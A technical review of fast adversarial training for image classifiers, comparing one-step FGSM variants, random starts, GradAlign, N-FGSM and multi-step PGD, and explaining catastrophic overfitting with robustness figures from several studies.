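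With m = 8 replays, a wide residual network reached 46.82% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 after 785 minutes of training. The PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.84% after 5,418 minutes. Fewer replays gave less robustness (33.92% for m = 2 and 41.15% for m = 4), and ten replays did not improve on eight. Clean accuracy fell steadily as m rose, from 91.45% with two replays to 83.94% with ten.

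Wong and colleagues noticed that each step of free training is an ordinary FGSM step, yet the resulting networks withstand PGD. They saw little reason why a perturbation for one batch should be a good starting point for the next, and guessed that the benefit came from starting anywhere other than the clean image. The guess needed testing because free training also resembles a multi-step attack with weight updates in between. Only the first of a batch's eight replays starts from the previous batch's δ, and the other seven continue from the perturbation already built for the same images.

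### The experiment on CIFAR-10

For the test, Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 30 epochs with a budget of 8. They borrowed half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. The learning rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. The evaluation attack used 50 steps of size 2 and ten restarts, so it computed 500 gradients per image. The figures are averages over three seeds.

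| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, clean start | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| Same, with early stopping | 8 | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| One step, previous batch's perturbation as start | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| One step, random start | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| One step, random start | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
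| One step, random start | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Same, with early stopping | 16 | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Changing only the starting point raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%. Even without replays, starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked nearly as well as starting from random noise. This supports the guess about free training.

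The step size mattered just as much. Wong and colleagues trained networks with step sizes from 1 to 16. Robust accuracy rose up to a step size of 10 and then stopped improving, and it was 0% with steps larger than 11. The best setting is therefore very close to the point where training fails. They measured these accuracies on test images, so choosing 10 may inflate the 46.06% a little. With a step of 16, the random start still affects where the attack computes the gradient, but every pixel ends at −8 or +8, as with ordinary FGSM.

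### Catastrophic overfitting and how to detect it

Wong and colleagues called the failures with a clean start and with large steps "catastrophic overfitting". In their learning curves for a clean start, the network first became reasonably robust. Then, within a couple of epochs, its error under FGSM fell while its accuracy under PGD dropped to 0%. The network had overfitted to the attack, so it failed even on its training images as soon as the attack changed, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones.

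Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the collapse on CIFAR-10 test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. The single step was therefore almost as strong an attack as PGD for most of training, and became useless only when the loss surface changed. This looks like the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues had described, but here the network reached it suddenly, after a period of real robustness.

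Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, both collapsed networks classified more than 85% of clean images correctly, more than the most robust one-step network did. Accuracy under FGSM is also misleading, because it rises when a network collapses.

Wong and colleagues instead run PGD-5 once on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch. If accuracy on this batch suddenly drops, they stop training and keep the network from before the collapse. One batch of 128 images is enough because the standard error at 40% accuracy is about four points, far smaller than a fall to zero. The check also adds little computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch of one-step training takes about 780 forward-backward pairs, and the check adds five.

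Early stopping recovered 38.86% robust accuracy for the clean start and 40.38% for the step size of 16, but clean accuracy was only about 71%. Judging by the training times, these runs stopped after roughly 19 and 22 of their 30 epochs, when the cyclic learning rate was still more than half its maximum. The networks missed the final epochs at a low learning rate, so part of their shortfall may come from unfinished training rather than from the attack.

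An end-of-epoch check can only report a collapse that has already happened. *SORA* proposes a signal called PertAlign that falls slightly earlier:

$$\mathrm{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x'+\delta,y)\big)$$

Here x′ is the image after the random start and δ is the gradient step. The cosine is 1 if the gradient points the same way before and after the step, and near 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Training already computes the gradient at x′ to make the step. The gradient at x′ + δ comes from the backward pass for the weight update, extended by one layer to reach the pixels, so the cosine takes almost no extra computation. In a run of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at about batch 3,825. With 128 images per batch, the cosine began to drop about an eighth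 of an epoch before the accuracies separated.

A collapsed network can be vulnerable to shorter steps than the one it trained on. *SORA* tested a network trained with a budget of 8 and found that its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply for a step of 2 but stayed high for a step of 6. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar problem in 2016, when networks trained with a fixed budget became robust only to that budget. To avoid this, they drew a random budget for each image.

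Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from the clean image changes practically every pixel by exactly −ε or ε, and the earlier randomized attack allows only one other value, 0, so the network may learn to be robust only at those values. Their evidence is histograms of PGD perturbations, which show pixel changes further from ±ε on a collapsed network than on a robust one. But one of their successful runs is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In that run, which reached 42.37%, each attack started from the previous batch's perturbation and took a step of exactly ε, so pixel changes were also limited to −ε, 0 and ε, except in pixels near black or white. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reject the explanation on other grounds.

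### Is one step as effective as seven?

Wong and colleagues claim that FGSM training with a random start is "as effective" as PGD training. Their robust accuracy matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 for a larger network, trained on a different schedule and evaluated with a weaker attack of 20 steps and no restarts. Under the fast schedule, with the same small network and the same strong evaluation attack, PGD-7 training reached 50.69% and one-step training reached 46.06%, a difference of 4.6 points.

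Andriushchenko and Flammarion found nearly the same gap over five seeds. Their networks had 45.60% robust accuracy with one step from a random start and 50.48% with PGD-10. The standard deviation was about 0.2 points in each case, so the difference is clearly not due to chance. One-step training does have slightly higher clean accuracy, at 83.81% compared with 82.46% for PGD-7.

The speedup from using a single step is also smaller than the headline figures. On the hardware that Wong and colleagues used, the 2017 code for PGD-7 would need 4,966 minutes. The fast schedule and the smaller network cut this to 68.8 minutes, a factor of 72, without changing the attack. Replacing seven steps with one cut it to 12.17 minutes, a further factor of 5.7, and part of that came from training for 30 epochs rather than 40.

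The advantage shrinks again if the aim is only to reach 45% robust accuracy. PGD-7 took 10 epochs and 17.49 minutes, while one-step training took 15 epochs but only 6.34 minutes, making it 2.8 times as fast. Free training took 80 epochs and 17.44 minutes, largely because it gained less from the cyclic learning rate.

On MNIST, one-step training comes much closer to PGD. With a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 88.77% after one-step training and 89.90% after training with 40 steps. When Wong and colleagues verified the one-step network exactly at a budget of 0.1, they found 96.8% robust accuracy, 0.1 points above the PGD network. This is the best evidence that one-step training can produce real robustness, because exact verification does not follow gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate its result. The verification covered only a small network, at a third of the budget used in training.

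The ImageNet experiment compares one-step training with free training and has no PGD-7 run. Robust accuracy was 43.43% with one step and 43.28% with free training at a budget of 2, and 30.18% and 31.08% at a budget of 4. One-step training took 12 hours rather than 52, partly because it used smaller images early in training and half-precision arithmetic, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower. Evaluating with ten restarts instead of one lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.14 points.

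Larger budgets are a more serious problem. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already reported label leaking and gradient masking with a single step of 16 on ImageNet, and similar problems on CIFAR-10 at budgets such as 12 or 16. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one-step training from the clean image worked on CIFAR-10 up to a budget of 6. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, it worked up to 9, but at 10 robust accuracy was 0%. Free training also collapsed at larger budgets. At a budget of 16, the random-start version with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy and PGD-10 training reached 30.65%, so the gap had grown to more than eight points.

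Using the time that one-step training saves to train for longer is also unsafe. In the longer runs of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed at about epoch 20 without a random start and at about epoch 70 with one. The 30-epoch schedule of Wong and colleagues ends well before epoch 70.

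## Why the random start helps one-step training

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wong and colleagues, a random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44% with almost no extra computation. Researchers have suggested that the random start might make the training perturbations more varied, make them shorter, or give the single step a more reliable direction. Experiments since 2020 count against greater variety as the explanation and suggest that length matters only indirectly. The benefit seems to depend mainly on whether the gradient at the attack's starting point still points toward higher loss where the step ends.

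Unless another attack is named, robust accuracies below are for PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

### Variety of the perturbations

Wong and colleagues blamed the collapse on training only at the corners of the allowed set, where every pixel change is −ε or ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD-10 on each CIFAR-10 image and then moving the result to a corner by setting every pixel change to −8 or 8. Over five seeds, training on these corners gave a robust accuracy of 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 and 0.00% for FGSM. The corner version of PGD-10 and FGSM both trained only on corners, so that restriction cannot explain why only FGSM collapsed.

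Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found the same with a one-step attack. They started each pixel's perturbation at either −ε or ε and took a step of 1.5ε, so after clipping it could only be ±0.5ε or ±ε. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 42.72% with this start and 42.69% with a uniform random start. On MNIST, it was 85.44% and 86.11% respectively, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds.

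### Length and the linear approximation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued instead that the random start works by shortening the perturbation. Suppose a pixel starts at a uniformly random value between −ε and ε, and the gradient pushes it up by α. A share α/(2ε) of the starting values leads to the upper limit, where the squared displacement is ε². The remaining pixels end evenly spread between α − ε and ε. The expected squared displacement is therefore

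$$\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^2+\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon}x^2\,dx \;=\; -\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

and a downward push gives the same result. An average length is never greater than the square root of the average squared length, so for an image with d pixel values and a step between 0 and 2ε,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

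With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the three terms in their Lemma 1 are −0.326ε², 0.781ε² and 0.333ε². They add up to 0.789ε², whose square root is 0.89ε, or 7.1 levels per pixel at a budget of 8. With a step of 2ε, the sum is exactly ε². Every pixel ends at a limit, as under plain FGSM, so the random start doesn't shorten the perturbation. At a budget of 8, this is a step of 16, the size at which Wong and colleagues' training collapsed.

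Length matters because FGSM treats the loss as linear. A second-order expansion shows what it leaves out:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla L(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so a perturbation 0.89 times as long in the same direction has an error only 0.79 times as large. This expansion requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error on real networks. They varied the length by setting some pixel changes to zero and found that the error also depended strongly on length in these networks.

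If perturbation length is what matters, a slightly shorter step from the clean image should work as well as a random start. A step of 7 from the clean image gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for a step of 10 from a random start and 36.35% for the usual step of 8 from the clean image. All three runs used early stopping on a 30-epoch schedule.

Longer training produced a different result. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs with attacks that started from the clean image, and varied the step size. The final network had 36.38% robust accuracy with a step of 5, but only 0.11% with a step of 6 and 0.03% with a step of 7. Training with a random start and a step of 8 did not collapse, even though its perturbations, at about 6.5 levels per pixel by Lemma 1, were longer than those from the clean image with a step of 6.

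Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also ran experiments that kept the perturbation's length constant. In one, they computed a one-step perturbation from a random start and stretched it to the length of an FGSM perturbation. Training collapsed with an original step of 8 levels but not with steps of 6 or less. The best checkpoint reached 43.8% with a step of 6 but only 34.05% with a step of 2, even though the stretched perturbations were equally long. A smaller step leaves the perturbation closer to the random noise it started from, which makes collapse less likely but weakens the attack.

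In another experiment, the step began at one random point but followed a gradient computed partway towards a second random point. This hardly affects the length of the perturbation, and the measured variety stayed about the same. Yet training collapsed earlier the closer the gradient was computed to the second point. Training also failed when the attack computed the gradient at the clean image and added the step to a random start, which leaves the expected length in Lemma 1 unchanged. A random start evidently helps only if the gradient is computed at the point where the step begins.

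Their MNIST results also include two attacks that differ in start and step size. The older attack of Tramèr and colleagues starts each pixel at ±ε/2 and takes a step of ε/2, while the other starts at ±ε and takes a step of ε. If the step's direction doesn't depend on the start, both attacks leave half the pixels unchanged and move the other half to a limit, so their perturbations are equally long and equally varied. But over five seeds, training with the first gave a robust accuracy of 31.83%, and training with the second gave 80.64%. Results for the first varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, but a gap of 49 points is hard to attribute to length or variety.

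The length account also measures distance from the wrong point. The attack computes its gradient at the random starting point, so the linear approximation has to hold from there to the end of the step. With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the root-mean-square distance between those two points is about 7.6 levels per pixel, only 5% less than FGSM's 8. That reduction seems too small to explain the whole effect.

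### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had a more direct measure of whether one gradient is enough. They called it gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

where η is a random point of the allowed set. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the set, and near zero if the two gradients are unrelated.

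For their 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, alignment was about 0.85 before training. Around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD collapsed, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell too. They also proved that alignment is at least 0.5 for a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights. This helps explain why alignment starts high and why one-step training works at first.

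They also found the cause of the drop in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares a pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, the filter's outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLU set them to zero and they contributed nothing to the gradient. Adding small random noise to the image made nearly half of the outputs positive.

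A simplified case shows how much this can change the gradient. A single filter is applied to 100 patches of an image, with equal output weights. Two patches are active on the clean image and 50 after adding noise, including the original 2. The cosine between the two gradients is then 2/√(2 × 50), or 0.2. In the four-filter network, setting the Laplace-like filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify such filters in deep networks.

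A drop in alignment at the moment of collapse might be only a symptom. To test this, GradAlign adds λ(1 − alignment) to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack remains plain FGSM, with a full step from the clean image. The penalty uses random points, but the network never trains to classify them. With GradAlign, robust accuracy at a budget of 8 was 47.58%, compared with 0.02% without it and 45.10% for the random start. Training did not collapse even at a budget of 32 or, in a separate test, after 200 epochs. Keeping the gradients aligned was therefore enough to prevent collapse, without making the perturbations shorter or noisier. GradAlign differentiates through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM.

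The order of events also supports this account. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained networks with FGSM and examined them every 50 batches. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness collapsed only after that. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw a later stage of the same process. While accuracy under PGD-10 was falling to zero, FGSM perturbations became ineffective at every length they tried. Afterward, perturbations about a fifth of the training length became effective again, but full-length ones did not.

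Training does not repair the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss. Pan interpolated in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD-10.

### Larger budgets and a second step

A single step has to cover more distance at a larger budget. On CIFAR-10, a random start only raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6 to 9. At budgets up to 6, all the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared performed about equally well. The following results are for training at larger budgets without early stopping. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

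| Training attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | SVHN, ε = 8 | SVHN, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, clean start | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| One step, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One step, clean start, GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| Two steps, clean start | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| Two steps, clean start, GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% | 47.02% | 31.26% |
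| Ten steps, clean start | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

The random start's success at a budget of 8 did not carry over to SVHN, where it gave 0.00%. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16, the one-step method trailed PGD-10 by about 11 points, reaching 22.24% with early stopping while PGD-10 reached 33.24% without it. Comparing only early-stopped runs understates the gap as eight points, because PGD-10 did not need early stopping and reached only 30.65% with it.

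A second gradient postpones the collapse but does not always prevent it. At a budget of 16, two-step training averages 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some seeds probably kept their robustness while others lost it. GradAlign raised the average by 20 points at that budget but had no effect at a budget of 8, where two-step training did not collapse.

The random start stopped helping when the attack took more than one step. At a budget of 8, two steps of 4 gave 48.43% from the clean image and 45.06% from a random start. Doubling the step size raised the random-start result to 48.07%, as expected from how far the steps can reach. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used no random start for PGD-10 because they found no benefit from it.

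### More noise and no clipping

Longer perturbations let training avoid a collapse at larger budgets, which suggests that a random start does not help by making perturbations shorter. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli lengthened them by leaving out the clipping after the step, so a pixel that started near the limit could move well past it. The largest budget at which training did not collapse rose from 8 to 11. At a budget of 8, robust accuracy rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.35% to 82.66%. The researchers selected checkpoints on test images, so the robust accuracies are probably slightly too high for both methods.

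de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, also removed the clipping and added stronger noise. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image rather than as part of the attack:

$$x' = x+\eta,\quad \eta\sim\mathcal{U}\big([-k,k]^d\big),\qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}}=x'+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

By default, k is 2ε and α is ε, so when ε is 8, a pixel can end up 24 levels from its clean value. The evaluation attack can still change each pixel by at most 8 levels.

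Clipping removes part of the gradient step, and it removes more as the noise grows, so the final perturbation reflects the attack less and the noise more. Suppose the limit is 8 levels, the noise moves a pixel up by 12, and the gradient step pushes it up by another 8. Clipping brings the total change back to 8, which is where clipping the noise alone would have left it, so the gradient step has no effect on that pixel.

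The next table applies the arithmetic of Lemma 1 to attacks with and without clipping. Without clipping, the expected squared change of a pixel is k²/3 + α². The first four rows come from the 200-epoch runs of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, and the others come from the 30-epoch runs of de Jorge and colleagues. All the runs used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8.

| Noise | Step | Clipping | Length per pixel | Collapse |
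|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | – | 5.0 | no |
| none | 6 | – | 6.0 | yes |
| up to 8 | 8 | yes | 6.5 | no |
| up to 8 | 8 | no | 9.2 | no |
| up to 8 | 10 | no | 11.0 | no |
| up to 8 | 12 | no | 12.9 | yes |
| up to 16 | 8 | no | 12.2 | no |

Step size helps separate the runs that collapsed from those that survived if one also accounts for the noise, because training tolerates a longer step with more noise. Perturbation length does not separate them. De Jorge and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own runs. With noise up to 8, a step of 10 gave 49.68% robust accuracy and a step of 12 gave zero. FGSM without noise collapsed even when they increased its step, so lengthening the perturbations does not prevent collapse by itself.

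Noise alone is not enough either, since training on noisy images without a gradient step gave no significant robustness to larger attacks. The noise seems to help by making the loss surface smoother, so that the gradient step remains effective. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface was distorted at the end of FGSM training, with or without the usual random start, but that N-FGSM left it undistorted, much as GradAlign does. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy with about a third of the compute. This fits the result that aligned gradients are sufficient, since strong noise appears to achieve indirectly what GradAlign enforces with a penalty. However, the evidence for the smoothing explanation comes from plots of the loss surface, not from an experiment that separates smoothness from the other effects of noise.

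N-FGSM's default noise level did not work in every setting. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network and a budget of 16, N-FGSM needed noise of 4ε, and on SVHN some large budgets required a shorter step instead. PGD-10 also stayed ahead of N-FGSM, by a margin that grew with the budget.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because two studies conflict at a budget of 6. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that robust accuracy collapsed to 0.1% with a random start, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. In contrast, de Jorge and colleagues found 16.49% with a random start and 0.08% with plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat their run over several seeds, and the seed could decide the result at a budget where either method may collapse. At smaller budgets, where neither method collapsed, both studies found that the random start slightly lowered robust accuracy. At a budget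 of 4, it fell from 30.6% to 27.8% in the first study and from 25.86% to 25.12% in the second. So when FGSM is already stable, a random start appears only to weaken the attack.

### Step sizes for individual images

A single step size for the whole training set may be too large for some images and smaller than necessary for others. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their input gradients and trained separate networks on images with small and large gradients. With a step of 10, none of these networks collapsed. As the step grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

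Their method, ATAS, therefore gives image i its own step:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}}$$

where vᵢ is a running average of the squared size of the image's gradient, and γ and c are constants. An image with a large gradient gets a short step. The attack already computes this gradient, so the adjustment adds almost no cost.

ATAS also replaces the random start with the perturbation that the same image received in the previous epoch, because a short step from a random point cannot reach the whole allowed set. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 3, a pixel that starts at −8 can only get to −5. If each epoch starts from the last perturbation, the pixel can cross the set over several epochs.

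Huang and colleagues tested the adaptive step separately by combining it with an ordinary random start on a wide residual network. Training did not collapse, although the average step was 10.8 levels, longer than the fixed step of 8 in their comparison run. They report that the full method achieves higher robust accuracy than earlier fast methods under several attacks, including AutoAttack. Shorter steps can thus help when used on the right images, even if the average step becomes longer. *SORA* (2025) describes a related approach that sets each image's step according to how similar the initial noise is to the gradient direction.

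Other evidence also suggests that the collapse starts with a minority of images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before a collapse, the one-step attack already lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Pan found that 16% of the validation images that were robust before the collapse lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. On these images, the network's score for the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next class, and images lost their robustness in a similar order in a second training run. Nobody has shown that the images with large gradients, those with small leads and those on which the attack lowers the loss are the same ones.

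### Comparison under AutoAttack

The studies above used different schedules and mostly PGD evaluations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also checked two of their methods with AutoAttack at a budget of 8. GradAlign fell to 44.54% and the random start to 42.80%. GradAlign stayed ahead, so its advantage was not an artefact of gradient masking. Pan gives AutoAttack results for many more methods, taken from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote. All were trained for 100 epochs at a budget of 8, with the checkpoint chosen on validation images.

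| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, clean start | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Prior-guided start | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

With the ordinary random start, results on CIFAR-10 still depend heavily on the seed (the standard deviation is 5.33 points). N-FGSM and GradAlign perform almost equally well there, with standard deviations of about half a point. The prior-guided method, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, starts from perturbations computed earlier in training and does about two points better. But it also penalizes differences between the network's outputs at the start and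 end of the attack, so the gain may not come from the starting perturbations alone.

Pan's own method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 over four seeds. It starts each pixel at ±ε/2, takes one step of ε and adds two penalties that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close. If validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 8 points, the method resets the weights to their running average. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed despite the random start and the penalties.

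Averaging the weights raised PGD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points, roughly three times the gap between N-FGSM and the prior-guided start. Most changes to the start had a smaller effect on one-step training. PGD with weight averaging is also more robust than every other method in this table, so beating plain PGD does not show that one step is as good as several.

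## Two large steps compared with seven small ones

By the K + 1 count, seven-step training takes four times as much computation as one-step training, but two-step training takes only one and a half times as much. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang tested whether two-step training produces a less robust network than seven-step training. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, both with a budget of 8 and a random start, and varied only the number and size of the training attack's steps. They used the 2017 attack, with seven steps of 2, for one network and two steps of 8 for the other.

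### One pair of networks

| Evaluation attack | Trained with 7 steps of 2 | Trained with 2 steps of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| FGSM | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| 2 steps of 8 | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| 7 steps of 2 | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| 20 steps of 2 | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| 100 steps of 2 | 47.2% | 46.2% |

Two-step training needed three forward-backward pairs per batch instead of eight, and the resulting network was only one point less robust under the longest attack. Wang and Zhang concluded that a stronger training attack does not necessarily produce a more robust network.

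However, the two training attacks are closer in strength than their step counts suggest. Against the network trained with seven steps, FGSM left 57.0% accuracy, the two-step attack left 53.0%, and the seven-step attack left 51.2%. Compared with FGSM, two long steps therefore produced about two thirds of the additional drop in accuracy that seven short steps did. This similarity makes it less surprising that the networks turned out alike.

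The lead of the seven-step network grows from almost nothing to one point as the evaluation attack gets longer, which may reflect a small real advantage. But Wang and Zhang report no repeat runs for this pair, and the size of the test set alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 0.7 points. Separate training runs can differ by more than that. Wang and Zhang's seven-step network had 47.6% robust accuracy under PGD-20, 1.8 points higher than the 45.8% Mądry and colleagues reported for a network trained with the same attack. This difference is larger than any gap between the two columns. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's later runs, under a stronger evaluation attack, two steps of 8 gave a result two points lower than ten steps. Training with two large steps instead of seven small ones therefore seems to lose one or two points at this budget.

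The experiment also predates AutoAttack. Wang and Zhang tested the seven-step network with a 100-step attack on Carlini and Wagner's loss function and measured 48.1% accuracy, slightly higher than under cross-entropy, but they give no such figure for the two-step network. AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues by three points. If it lowered the accuracy of either the two-step or the seven-step network by two points and the other by four, the one-point gap between them would triple or reverse, depending on which lost more.

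One pair of networks is enough to refute the claim that training needs seven steps to reach about 46% robust accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8, but it can't establish that two steps are as good as seven, especially at larger budgets. On ImageNet, Wang and Zhang used a budget of 16 and two steps of 8, because a single step of 16 had caused gradient masking. Their method there also altered the training labels and aimed the attack at the most likely wrong class. A 152-layer residual network trained this way had 46.5% accuracy against a ten-step attack towards random classes, but only 26.6% against a 100-step one. A network of the same depth from earlier work, trained with 30 steps, had 52.5% and 41.7%. Its training attack also used random target classes, which may explain part of its lead. When a 100-step attack could aim for any wrong class, the two networks had almost the same accuracy,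 7.4% and 7.3%.

### Gradient size as the explanation

Wang and Zhang suggest that robustness depends on the size of the input gradient. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the average squared length of the gradient was 395.0 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network's gradients were about a tenth as long. Their argument rests on a linear approximation of the loss:

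$$L(x+\delta)\;\lesssim\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

The last term, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient values, is the rise in loss that FGSM would achieve if the loss were linear. Adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbed images, so it should reduce both the clean loss and the gradient. Once the loss is nearly flat around an image, extra attack steps raise it only slightly, and it should matter less whether the training attack took two steps or seven.

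Their measurements do not test this account, because they compare an adversarially trained network with an undefended one, rather than the two-step network with the seven-step one. A small gradient at the image is also weak evidence of robustness. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so a gradient a tenth as long moves the pixels just as far. The attack fails only if the loss stays low throughout the allowed set. The undefended network also had some test images with a gradient of practically zero, and its smallest squared gradient length, 3.0 × 10⁻³², was below the minimum for the adversarially trained network.

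Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found an extreme case in a published CIFAR-10 defence that did not use adversarial training. PGD left the network with 90.2% accuracy at a budget of 8 because vanishing gradients stopped the attack. Croce and Hein then divided the network's logits by a million, which changes none of its decisions but keeps the gradient from rounding to zero. With the same step size, PGD left 12.9% accuracy.

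Where the pixels end up may explain the result better. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran seven-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measured the share of pixel values at the limit after each step. It was 31.7% after one step, 74.5% after three and 86.9% after seven. If most pixels finish at a limit anyway, an attack loses little by taking steps too large to leave them in between. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, moving every pixel change in a PGD-10 perturbation to −8 or 8 did not reduce the trained network's robustness. Two steps might then be nearly enough if they reach the limits and the second step corrects some of the directions the first got wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation on Wang and Zhang's pair.

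### Steps that are too short

To bring every pixel to either limit from a random start, an attack must be able to move each pixel by twice the budget. Wang and Zhang's two steps of 8 add up to exactly that distance. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, halving the step size to 4 lowered the trained network's robust accuracy by three points.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked small neural networks that detect phishing pages or malicious network traffic from tables of features. They attacked the networks only after training. Every feature had a standard deviation of 1, and the attack budgets ranged from 0 to 0.30. Their "robustness index" is the average accuracy over that range, so a stronger attack gives a lower index.

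In an earlier study, Rajhans and Khawarev had found PGD weaker than FGSM, which is odd for an attack that repeats FGSM and corrects it along the way. They therefore ran ten-step PGD with five step sizes. These are the results for UNSW-NB15, a dataset of network traffic:

| Attack | Step size | Reach | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | full budget | full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD-10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
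| PGD-10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD-10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD-10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

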